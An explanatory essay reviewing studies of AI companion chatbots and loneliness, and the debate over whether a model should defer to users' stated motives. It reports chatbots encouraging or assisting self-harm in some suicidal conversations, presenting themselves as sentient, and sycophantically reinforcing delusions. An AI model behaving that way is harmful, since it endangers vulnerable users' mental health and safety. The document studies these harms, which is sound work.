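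None of the direct links was clearly different from zero. After accounting for his initial wellbeing, a man who used Character.AI heavily at the start and then stopped would not be expected to have noticeably lower wellbeing a year later. People who were still using it heavily did slightly worse.

The effects are small even if they are real. Someone who began one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by continuing, a difference that neither they nor their friends would notice.

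The indirect link through continued use was clear for users' own descriptions but not for their stated motive. This doesn't show that descriptions predict harm and stated motives don't, because the results for the two measures were nearly the same. The coefficient between companionship at follow-up and wellbeing was −0.06 for both. The 95% interval was −0.13 to 0.01 for the stated motive and −0.13 to just below zero for the descriptions, so only the descriptions met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

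The question about motive also changed between the two surveys, which makes the comparison rougher. The evidence that people who *say* they come for companionship do worse over the year is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being", implies. The main displacement analysis doesn't test their stated motive.

A bigger difficulty is that the researchers measured continued use in the same survey as wellbeing. They tried to address this by simulating chatbot use between the surveys from weighted averages of the two real measurements, plus random noise. The links between use and wellbeing stayed negative, but the simulated values add no new information about actual use between the surveys. The links also grew weaker as the researchers gave more weight to the first survey, the only one that came before the outcome.

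Most of the 743 participants who were lost didn't refuse to return, which makes the loss less alarming. Roughly 704 of them, about 60% of the original sample, had left Prolific, the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Those who did return had lower wellbeing at the start and used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't.

Comparing the paper's averages from the two surveys is misleading because the first averages cover everyone, while the second cover only those who returned, who were less happy to begin with. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, and average sense of belonging was 4.50 and then 3.82. These differences alone don't show that a year of Character.AI made people less happy. Even a real decline could have had other causes, since the study had no group that didn't use chatbots.

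The first survey appears to share most of its participants with the earlier Character.AI study, so only the second survey is clearly new evidence. The first survey and the earlier study had the same entry requirements and pay, and their study periods overlap. Their average answers to shared questions about intensity differ by less than a tenth of a point.

### How relief and lasting loneliness can both be real

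A chatbot could reduce a person's loneliness every evening and still increase it over a year. The reduction is relative to how lonely they felt before each chat, while the increase is relative to how lonely they would have felt if they had spent those evenings differently.

Suppose the man with the ship's doctor usually rates his loneliness at 50 out of 100, and a chat brings it down to 40 for the night. Twice a week, he chats instead of phoning his sister. Each missed call raises his usual loneliness by a tenth of a point, too little to notice. After a year and 104 missed calls, his usual level is about 60. A chat still lowers his loneliness by 10 points, but only to about 50, which was his usual level a year earlier.

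This can happen even if nothing in the chats is harmful, and a safety team would find nothing wrong in the transcripts. Whether he ends up worse off depends entirely on what the chats replace. If they had replaced television, his usual level would have stayed at 50 and he would have gained some pleasant evenings.

Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. The comparison usefully ties a chatbot's value to what else is available. In the student trial, the alternative was another new student on the same campus. UBC quotes Dunn as saying that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Nobody has shown this over a long period, and she told the Association for Psychological Science that it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

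Relief from loneliness might also do harm by removing a reason to seek company. Loneliness can push someone to call a friend, and they may not call if a chatbot eases the feeling. The little evidence on this points the other way. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users wanted company more than people who played word games did, at least for the first two weeks.

### Do chatbots replace people, or do lonely people seek out chatbots?

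The missed phone calls are a case of displacement. The rival account is that chatbots have little effect on loneliness, but lonely people use them more. On this account, the man talks to the ship's doctor because he and his sister stopped speaking.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person. This is consistent with displacement, meaning a fall in time spent with other people, but they measured time in person only in the second survey, so they couldn't show a fall. Someone who has seen few people since childhood would count as evidence of displacement just as much as someone who gave up a weekly card game.

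Their analysis also didn't test the rival account. It predicted later chatbot use from earlier use but left out earlier wellbeing, so it can't show whether unhappy people went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn found that they did, with both of their measures. This is the most consistent result in the year-long studies, and it supports the rival account.

The amount of time people spend with chatbots is another problem for a simple version of displacement. In the first Character.AI survey, the average answer about daily use fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes". Half an hour a day can't take up much of the time most people have for others. It could still replace an important conversation, such as a nightly talk with a partner. The heaviest users also spent far more time than the average, at over three hours a day.

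Randomised trials are the best way to test whether chatbots displace human contact, and so far none has clearly found that they do. In one trial, people who used Replika saw no change in social health compared with people who played word games. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who talked to a flattering AI spent about as much time with others as people who didn't. But these trials asked for little use. Ten minutes a day for 21 days is three and a half hours, which most people could take from scrolling on their phones, so a trial like that can't show what happens to someone who chats for three hours a night.

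Chatbots can also lead to more human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes another of Dunn's experiments, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. If the ship's doctor helped the man work out what to say to his sister, it would add to his human contact rather than displace it.

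The same article reports a decline in conversation that began well before modern chatbots. Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague analysed audio recordings from 22 studies and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total loss of 28%. Chatbots can't have caused that decline, though other technology may have. Many people were therefore already talking less when chatbots arrived, and the rival account depends on this.

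There is better evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots than that using chatbots makes people lonelier. It is still plausible that chatbot use increases loneliness slightly, and if both effects are real, they would reinforce each other. The most direct test would be to take chatbots away from people who already use them, as one experiment has done with AI more generally.

### Why wellbeing scores are more dependable than reported motives

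All these conclusions rest on questionnaires. If people can't reliably explain why they use a chatbot, they may not reliably report how lonely they are either.

Even Nisbett and Wilson thought people could report a state they are in, as the item "I feel lonely" requires, but people often have to guess at causes, as when they are asked "Why do you use this app?"

Guingrich and Graziano's trial used both kinds of question. Participants completed scales for loneliness and social health, and also rated how much their daily activity had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Among Replika users, those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike believed it had helped them more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their social health scores.

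The word-game results are another reason to doubt these beliefs. People who played Wordle and similar games and people who talked to a companion chatbot did not differ significantly in how they rated the effect on their social lives. After a week, players who attributed more of a mind to the games also thought the games had done more for their relationships. It is much more reliable to ask people how connected they feel at the start and end of a trial, and estimate the effect by comparing groups, than to ask them what a chatbot did for them.

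Wellbeing questionnaires also ask several questions, so that errors in single answers partly cancel out. A common measure of how well the answers agree is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions of equal variance with an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The six wellbeing questions in Zhang and colleagues' study had an alpha of 0.88 in the first survey. This corresponds to an average correlation between questions of about 0.55, so one question alone would have a reliability of only about 0.55. A stated motive usually comes from one question, as did Folk and Dunn's measure of emotional isolation. Alpha measures whether answers are consistent, not whether they are true, so a person determined to look cheerful will raise it by answering all six questions cheerfully.

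In the same study, people's wellbeing scores also predicted their scores a year later with a coefficient of about 0.75, which is too high for scores that are mostly noise. The coefficients for companionship were lower, at 0.23 for the stated motive and 0.28 for users' own descriptions. But this gap exaggerates how unreliable reports of motive are, because motives can really change, the question about motive had also changed, and the researchers scored everyone who had quit as zero.

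A good measure should also respond to events known to matter. In Folk and Dunn's study, people reported less social connection after a breakup.

Constant errors do less damage to wellbeing scores than to stated motives. If someone always rates their life one point too high, the error disappears when a researcher subtracts their January score from their December score. In a randomised trial, such people should also be equally common in every group. A misreported motive doesn't cancel out, because researchers use it to group people by motive. If half of those who come for company say "entertainment", they will be in the wrong group, and the measured difference between the groups will shrink.

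Some errors in participants' answers change over time. Participants know whether they have been talking to a chatbot or writing in a journal, and may answer as they think they should. Low mood may also bias several answers at once, so that people overestimate their chatbot use and underestimate how many people care about them.

The hardest error to detect is a change in what people compare their lives with. Such a change may explain why the flattered participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study became less satisfied with their social lives, though they may still have reported their satisfaction accurately. To find out what had changed, a researcher would need to ask them both how satisfied they were and whom they had seen that week, and ideally ask their friends as well.

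## Whether a stated motive shows who will be harmed

A stated motive can be associated with higher average risk and still be a poor way to identify the people who come to harm. The man with the ship's doctor, for example, says he uses Character.AI for fun. A company that protected only users who say they come for companionship would overlook him, even if those users do worse on average.

### Higher risk and missed harm

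Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 120 of them give companionship as their motive, about the same share as on Character.AI. Suppose also that over a year, 20% of those 120 are harmed in some way, such as by losing touch with their friends, compared with 10% of the other 880.

| Stated motive | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Anything else | 88 | 792 | 880 |
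| All users | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, users who give companionship as their motive are twice as likely to be harmed as other users. But 88 of the 112 harmed users (79%) gave another motive, so restricting the chatbot only for people who state companionship would miss them. It would also restrict 96 people who would not have been harmed, four for every harmed user it covered.

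The rule might not help all of the other 24 either. If their risk had been the same as everyone else's, 12 of them would have been harmed anyway. A restriction that lowered their risk to that level would therefore prevent 12 of the 112 cases, or about 11%.

More generally, if a share *p* of users state a motive and their risk is *R* times that of other users, their share of all the harm is

*pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*)

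If 12% of users name companionship as their motive (*p* = 0.12), their risk would have to be more than seven times that of other users (*R* > 7) for them to account for half of the harm. Character.AI users who named companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, but the difference was too small to suggest a sevenfold risk.

A company could use a broader measure, such as the keywords that put 51% of Character.AI users in the companionship group. If that group also had double the risk, it would include about 76 of the 112 harmed users, but the rule would also restrict about 434 people who would not have been harmed anyway.

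### Giving up AI for two weeks

The example assumes that people with other motives also come to harm. The best evidence that they might is an experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, who used AI mostly for work and other practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Four of its authors also worked on the Character.AI studies, but the participants and data are new.

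Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They rated how often they used it for productivity, social interaction, entertainment and novelty, and 84.4% gave productivity their highest rating. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. However, about four in five participants had used AI for social purposes at some point.

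A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. It couldn't detect use of other assistants on phones, so the researchers relied on participants to report that. Of those who finished the trial, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

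| Outcome over the two weeks | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (unclear) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 (unclear) |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 (unclear) |

The paper's abstract reports an increase in time spent socialising. The average difference over the two weeks was unclear, but the difference grew as the break went on. Mood and general wellbeing showed no clear change.

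Some participants explained how a break from a work tool could affect their social lives. In 7.7% of the written comments from the 14-day group, people described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking family for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% said their social lives had improved, and a similar share reported little or no change.

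A woman who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken could truthfully say in a survey that she uses it for practical help. But if she would otherwise have phoned her mother, she has also lost a conversation. Asking about her motive would not reveal this loss, because it comes from what the chatbot replaced.

Zhao and colleagues found that the break reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, but the effect didn't depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day before the break. They did not compare people with different motives, so we can't tell from the study whether the break helped productivity users as much as others. If it had helped only the 15.6% who didn't put productivity first, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.64 standard deviations (0.10 / 0.156) to produce the overall reduction of 0.10. That is implausibly large, so the break probably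 helped at least some of the productivity users.

The effect is small and uncertain. With a difference of 0.10, a random member of the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers tested two separate main hypotheses, about loneliness and mood, and did not correct for testing both. With a correction, the result would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although they had predicted its direction.

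Unequal payment is another difficulty. People in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for keeping to the break, and those in the one-day group earned $5.71. Money might cheer people up or pay for an evening out, though the absence of any effect on mood is some evidence against this. The bonus may also have influenced who stayed in the study, since 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Adjusting for this difference in completion gave similar results but can't rule out bias from dropout.

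Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone paid to avoid AI for two weeks can guess that the researchers expect the break to help, and may notice lunches with friends more than usual. Giving the comparison group a one-day break made the two groups' experiences more alike, but participants still knew whether their break lasted one day or 14.

In the follow-up survey, two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group reported spending much less time with AI than the one-day group did (−0.43 standard deviations). Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, logged time did not differ significantly between the groups (−0.11). People may have reported the change they thought they should have made, but the records are too noisy to show whether they did. The p-value implies an interval of roughly −1.0 to 0.8, which includes the reported difference.

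At the same follow-up, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The difference was slightly larger than during the break, even though they were free to use AI again. Perhaps they kept asking other people for help. If they underreported their AI use, whatever led them to do so may also have affected their answers about loneliness.

Even so, this is the only experiment described here that took AI away from established users. It is moderately good evidence that people who use AI for practical help can lose some human contact. A company that assumed users who cite "productivity" are safe would miss that loss, which could be large in total because so many people use AI for such help.

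### Sorting users into profiles

Some researchers look for types of user instead of classifying people by one answer. Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and used an algorithm to group people with similar habits, personalities and social lives. They settled on seven groups.

People who wanted emotional support fell into groups with very different levels of loneliness and social connection, so that motive would not distinguish between them. The largest group, "well-adjusted moderate users" (23% of the sample), mostly started out of curiosity and continued for emotional support. They had low loneliness and strong social networks. "Lonely moderate users" (14%) also came for emotional support, along with companionship, but they were lonely and had few social ties.

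Companionship was a better guide, since it was a prominent motive in all three lonely groups and not in the others. However, the researchers identified each group's motives by reading the answers of only 15 of its members, then checked the results with an automated analysis of the whole sample.

High scores for problematic use did not reliably indicate loneliness either. "Fulfilled dependent users" (18%) had the longest sessions and scored about as high for problematic use as the lonely moderate users, but they were less lonely than average. They also reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people, although people are poor judges of such effects.

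The seven types are less distinct than their names suggest. A standard check, the silhouette score, compares each person's average distance from their own group (*a*) with their average distance from the nearest other group (*b*):

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means that someone clearly belongs in their group, and a score near 0 means that they could as easily be in the next one. The average was −0.04. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of "some overlap", which understates it, since the average person was about as close to another group as to their own. They also used loneliness to form the groups, so we would expect the groups to differ in loneliness.

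In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for types of user among 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes. They reanalysed the survey behind *Measuring Machine Companionship*, so their study adds no new participants. Their method, latent profile analysis, assumes that a sample contains hidden groups with different average answers, and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. They used five measures, including how far practical reasons motivated people and how much people felt the AI had become part of themselves.

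The table lists the five groups from least to most attached, with average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. "Closeness" measures how much people felt that talking to the AI met their need for connection and care.

| Group | Share of users | Practical motivation | Closeness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.56 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 5.40 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
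| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 5.21 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 6.23 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.95 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The most attached users also had the strongest practical motivation. If a survey had made them choose between usefulness and company, many might honestly have chosen usefulness, and researchers would have recorded them as practical users.

Part of this pattern may come from how people answer questionnaires. The practical reasons were words such as "effective" and "useful", and someone who adores a chatbot will probably agree with any compliment. Some people also choose high numbers for everything. These habits can't be the whole explanation, because the most attached group gave only middling answers (3.94) about whether the AI could have feelings, although this group contains only about 30 people.

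The most attached group was also the least lonely. The AI may have eased their loneliness, or people with full social lives may also find it easy to befriend a chatbot, but the survey can't show which. Group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, so knowing someone's group would hardly help a company guess how lonely they are.

### What motive adds to better information

A stated motive might be related to harm only because lonely people are more likely to give companionship as their motive. In that case, asking users about their motive wouldn't help a company predict harm if it already knew how lonely they were.

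Suppose we know three correlations: between motive and later harm (*r*ₘₕ), between motive and loneliness (*r*ₘₗ), and between loneliness and later harm (*r*ₗₕ). When motive and loneliness are both used to predict harm, the standardised coefficient for motive is

β = (*r*ₘₕ − *r*ₘₗ × *r*ₗₕ) / (1 − *r*ₘₗ²)

If the correlations were 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, the coefficient for motive would be zero, because 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Motive would still correlate with harm but would add nothing to the prediction. If the correlation between motive and harm were 0.15 instead, the coefficient would be about 0.05.

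These numbers are invented because the studies described here don't report real ones. Liu and colleagues come closest, with a model that explains about half the variation in loneliness among the users they studied.

| Predictor of loneliness | β |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) | 0.36 |
| Size of social network | −0.32 |
| Problematic chatbot use | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
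| Session length | 0.06 (unclear) |

The paper's model predicted loneliness well without including motive. That doesn't show that motive is useless, because the paper didn't report how much adding it would improve the model. The model also predicted loneliness on the day of the survey rather than any later harm, and current loneliness is almost certain to be related to personality.

There is a little evidence that stated motive helps show who will be harmed, beyond what willingness to confide shows. Among Character.AI users, greater willingness to confide was associated with lower wellbeing mainly in those who named companionship as their main use. But the wellbeing score in that study included loneliness, so the researchers couldn't test whether motive still mattered among equally lonely people. Over the following year, stated motive did not clearly predict lower wellbeing.

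A proper test would measure motive, loneliness, social ties and intensity of use at the start, then compare how well models with and without motive predict harm a year later. Researchers should test the models on a separate group of people, because adding any variable makes a model fit the data used to build it at least slightly better.

Companies rarely know how lonely their users are, so a stated motive could still be useful as an easily collected substitute. But a company that is going to ask its users one question could ask directly about loneliness, which people report more reliably than their reasons for opening an app.

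### Rare and severe harms

Delusions, suicidal crises and extreme dependence are much rarer than loneliness, which makes the people at risk even harder to identify. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common these problems are among ChatGPT users.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
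| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 900 million weekly users, these shares would come to about 630,000 people for the first row and 1.35 million for each of the others, with some people counted more than once. The estimates are over a year old. They also don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because some people in a group this large would be in crisis anyway.

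OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. Suppose 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest, or about 500 people. The measured rate would be 0.095% instead of the true rate of 0.05%, and more than half of the people flagged would be false alarms. A less sensitive detector could miss many real cases.

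OpenAI did not report why these people used ChatGPT. Suppose 12% of users stated companionship as their motive and were five times as likely as other users to show signs of psychosis. At OpenAI's rate, 700 out of a million users would show signs in a given week, and about 284 of them would be among the 120,000 who stated companionship. A rule applied to everyone who stated that motive would affect more than 400 people for each one who showed signs, and would still miss 59% of such people.

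A user's conversations can be far more informative than a stated motive. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her messages revealed the danger, whatever motive she might have given in a survey.

### How harmed users began

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports, the largest collection of cases described here. People had sent the reports to the Human Line Project, a support group for those who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Thirty-nine of the 185 reports mentioned a hospital admission, and four mentioned a death by suicide.

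Morrin and colleagues call companionship the most common reason for use, but its 37 reports (20.0%) are only one more than those for creativity or leisure. The ranking of reasons changes when the reports are grouped by who wrote them.

| Reason for use | Reports by users (95) | Reports by others (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% | 20.0% |
| Creativity or leisure | 33.7% | 4.4% | 19.5% |
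| Emotional support or mental health | 30.5% | 5.6% | 18.4% |
| Work or education | 25.3% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Advice | 25.3% | 4.4% | 15.1% |

Users' own accounts are the better guide to motive because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask why the person had used the chatbot. Creativity or leisure was the most common reason users gave, and about two-thirds did not mention companionship. A psychiatric diagnosis, at 54.7%, was more common than any reason for use.

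The 31.6% still looks high next to Pew's finding that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship, so companionship users may well be overrepresented among people who are harmed. But the two figures come from very different questions, and people who have lost a relationship with a chatbot may be especially likely to join a support group. The size of any extra risk is unknown without reports from similar users who were not harmed.

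The reports also don't establish how people began using chatbots, because they describe events after the fact. A student who first used a chatbot for essays and later fell in love with it might well give companionship as the reason for using it.

Chat logs could avoid this problem of memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who had experienced psychological harm. Some logs came through the Human Line Project, so some of these users may also be among Morrin and colleagues' cases. The labeling model detected delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and found that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

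The researchers' summaries describe users whose problems began in different kinds of conversation. One user began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another fell in love while writing a screenplay with the chatbot. A third talked about physics and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Others had been discussing their mental health. All 19 users expressed affection for the chatbot at some point, so the summaries contain no evidence that starting with a practical or creative task protected people from forming a bond.

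Moore and colleagues did not record each user's motive at the start, and their summaries often describe the main subject of the chats rather than the first one. Five of the 19 people supplied only one conversation, so their logs may not include the beginning. Even a complete log would show only what someone first asked for. A lonely man might open with a question about his CV because he doesn't know how else to start.

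In the logs, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot responded by discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and by encouraging or assisting self-harm in 9.9%. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model, but *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversations from 18 users with similar experiences and found that these models still reinforced delusions in some of the same ways.

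Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot. But the study included only people who had come to harm, so it can't show how many others flirt with chatbots safely, or whether romance is a better warning sign than a stated motive.

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had such experiences. They had often begun with practical uses such as productivity or creative work, and some reported romantic attachments they had not originally sought. The interviews don't independently confirm the logs, because many of the same people took part in both studies. People who feel ashamed of what happened may also prefer to remember a sensible beginning.

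*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes an accountant who began with everyday office tasks. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) collects published cases, including a man who developed delusions after long use of AI for work, little sleep and an earlier drug-induced psychosis. Another is someone with bipolar disorder who had used AI as a mental health aid. These cases show that severe harm can follow a practical start, but not how often it does.

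None of these studies recorded motives before the harm began, so they cannot show what share of severely harmed users came for companionship. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis, a study that recorded motives beforehand would need to question about 140,000 people to find 100 such users.

A company could study this with far fewer people by starting with users who showed severe signs. It could match each of them with several others who joined in the same week and used the chatbot about as much, then compare their first conversations. For later cases, it could also ask every new user for a motive at sign-up and record the answer, so that nobody would have to remember it after a crisis.

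## How far a model should act on a stated motive

Suppose Character.AI asked every new user for a motive, and the man with the ship's doctor ticked "entertainment". Some months later, between two sea battles, he mentions that he has stopped going to the pub with his friends. The chatbot could go on to the next battle, have the doctor ask about the friends, or drop the story and suggest that he ring one of them. His answer at sign-up favours going on with the battle, but it is unclear how much it should count. Some people would have the model defer to what users say they want, and others would have it override them when their wellbeing may suffer.

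### The case for deference

A defender of deference could argue from five premises:

1. Users know why they use the chatbot.
2. They say so truthfully.
3. The motive is stable and their own.
4. Serving the motive serves their interests.
5. Nobody else is better placed to judge those interests.

If all five are true, the model should act on the stated motive.

Research on introspection suggests that people know their purposes better than they know the causes of their habits. There is a good case for a model acting on the stated purpose alone in a single conversation. The case is weaker when a company is deciding how a chatbot playing a ship's doctor should respond on a user's two-hundredth night, because by then the habit matters more than any one purpose, and the user can't explain the habit well.

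It is harder to judge whether users answer truthfully, because none of the surveys described here could detect concealment. The best reply from a defender of acting on stated motives is that concealing a motive is also a choice. A woman who ticks "productivity" because she would rather not tell a technology company that she is lonely has decided what the company may know. If the chatbot treats her as lonely anyway, it overrules that decision too. But she probably wasn't deciding how the chatbot should behave for the next year, since most people who fill in a sign-up form just want to get past it.

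Stated motives aren't very stable. On Character.AI, naming companionship as a main use only weakly predicted naming it again a year later, and in the OpenAI and MIT trial, a month of personal conversations made people more eager to confide in AI. The company could ask users about their motives again every few months. That would correct an outdated answer, but it wouldn't correct for a motive the product itself had produced, because users would report that motive just as sincerely each time.

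The fourth premise, that serving the motive serves the user's interests, is the weakest. When Zhao and colleagues paid people who mostly used AI for practical tasks to stop for two weeks, they became slightly less lonely, which would be hard to predict from the motive "productivity". A defender of the premise can reply that people's interests include more than wellbeing scores measure. People write novels and train for marathons knowing that they will be tired and short of company, and we don't expect shoe manufacturers to stop them. If the man would rather finish his naval saga than be slightly less lonely, finishing it may serve him better. But a marathon runner knows roughly what she is giving up. The man in the earlier example never chose to trade company for his saga, because each missed phone call made him lonelier by an amount too small to notice.

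John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of the last premise in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that adults care more about their own welfare than anyone else does, and know their own feelings and circumstances far better. A company knows some things the man doesn't, such as how thousands of people with the same habit have fared. But it knows very little about his friends, who may have moved away or become very hard to be around. His sister is probably a better judge than the company, but the chatbot can't consult her. In most conversations, most adults seem to be better judges of their own welfare than the company is. The premise is less convincing for children, whom Mill excluded, and for somebody having a psychotic episode.

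### The case for overriding

The opposite argument needs several premises of its own:

1. Some chatbot use lowers people's wellbeing.
2. Wellbeing questionnaires measure what matters to those people.
3. A company can find out who is affected without harming them in other ways.
4. It will use that knowledge for their benefit.

If these are true, a model should override a stated motive when the user's wellbeing may suffer.

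The studies mostly report average effects, which can be a bad guide to how one person is affected. Suppose heavy companionship use lowers wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 37% of heavy users benefit, and a model that discouraged everyone would make those users worse off. The 0.3 is invented, and to estimate the real figure, researchers would have to give the same people a chatbot and take it away several times.

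Supporters of overriding stated motives can reply that public health policy also relies on averages. For example, everyone is expected to wear a seat belt, although few people will ever need one. But a seat belt barely inconveniences a safe driver, while a chatbot that becomes distant could deprive a lonely person of their only conversation that evening.

The measures are also open to dispute. A contented hermit can score poorly on the questionnaires described earlier, and so can someone who finds that a chatbot calms them. Philosophers still disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, of getting what you want, or of having certain things such as friendship, and anyone who writes a wellbeing questionnaire has to take a side. A supporter of overriding could avoid the dispute by acting only when someone is doing badly on every account, such as a man who sleeps three hours a night,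 has lost his job and hates the app. This limit is sensible, but it would rule out acting on nearly all of the mild loneliness that the studies detected.

A company has to analyse private conversations to find users who are doing badly. Some users confide in a chatbot because nobody will act on what they tell it, like the person in the Elon University poll who used one to vent suicidal feelings. If they learn that the company scores their chats for loneliness, they may stop confiding or move to an app with no safeguards. The best reply to this objection is that the chatbot has to process every message anyway, and a listener who notices that you sound low isn't spying on you. That justifies a gentler answer in the same conversation, but not keeping a loneliness score on someone's account, where an advertiser or a hacker might get hold of it.

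Finally, companies profit from the use they would be judging. A firm that depends on subscriptions has a reason to conclude that its heaviest users are thriving, and one facing lawsuits has a reason to treat everybody as fragile. Supporters of overriding can fairly point out that deference has the same problem, because the company also writes the sign-up question, sets the default personality and decides how the model treats a user who chooses "entertainment". Under either approach, outsiders should be able to see the company's rules and check the results. But a user who disagrees with the company's judgement can do more about it if the company defers to what he says.

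Both arguments treat overriding as a single act, although a model can do anything from asking one question to ending the role-play. Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot is harming a user, *B* the benefit of some step to a user it is harming, and *C* the cost of that step to a user it isn't. The step is worth taking if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In the last section's invented example, people who stated companionship as their motive had a 20% risk of harm and everyone else had a 10% risk. Suppose that asking about the man's friends benefits a harmed user by 20 points and irritates an unharmed one by 1 point. The question is then worth asking at any risk above about 5%, so the model should ask both groups. Ending the role-play might also benefit a harmed user by 20 points but leave an unharmed one 10 points worse off. That requires a risk above 33%, so the model shouldn't do it to either group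 on the basis of a stated motive. A limit on late-night sessions that benefits a harmed user by 20 points and leaves an unharmed one 4 points worse off requires a risk above about 17%. The stated motive would change what the company should do only for a step like this, where the required risk falls between the two groups' risks.

### What people say, do and would choose

A company that trusts neither its users' answers nor its own judgement may look for better evidence of what users want. A stated preference is what somebody says they would choose. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from that person's choices. An informed preference is what the person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. The man may say he prefers sea battles and spend most of his time talking about his sister. If he knew what he was losing because of the missed calls, he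 might prefer to ring her. The company can observe what he says and does, but has to guess at his informed preference.

*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which are a person's actual interests. It identifies five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose consequences are spread over time. For example, workers who stay at their employer's default pension contribution are choosing passively, so their inaction is weak evidence of how much they want to save.

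Companion apps can meet all five conditions. A new user starts with a companion whose personality the company chose. He has never had such a companion and can't easily predict how it will affect him. The app sends him messages urging him to come back, and he gets comfort right away, while any loss of friends comes later.

Beshears and colleagues recommend combining six kinds of evidence about people's real interests: statistical models that allow for mistakes, choices people have to make actively, choices they settle on after long experience, the pooled choices of many people, self-reports, and choices made with better information. A stated motive is a self-report, so on this view a company should use it alongside other evidence. Long experience may be a worse guide to chatbots than to pensions, however, because chatbots can change their users' preferences, while a saver can learn about shares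 for ten years without coming to like them more.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan criticise treating engagement as a revealed preference. They model a platform that aims to benefit its users but can observe only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side, which keeps using the platform while the content is tempting, and a deliberate side, which considers whether the content is worth the time.

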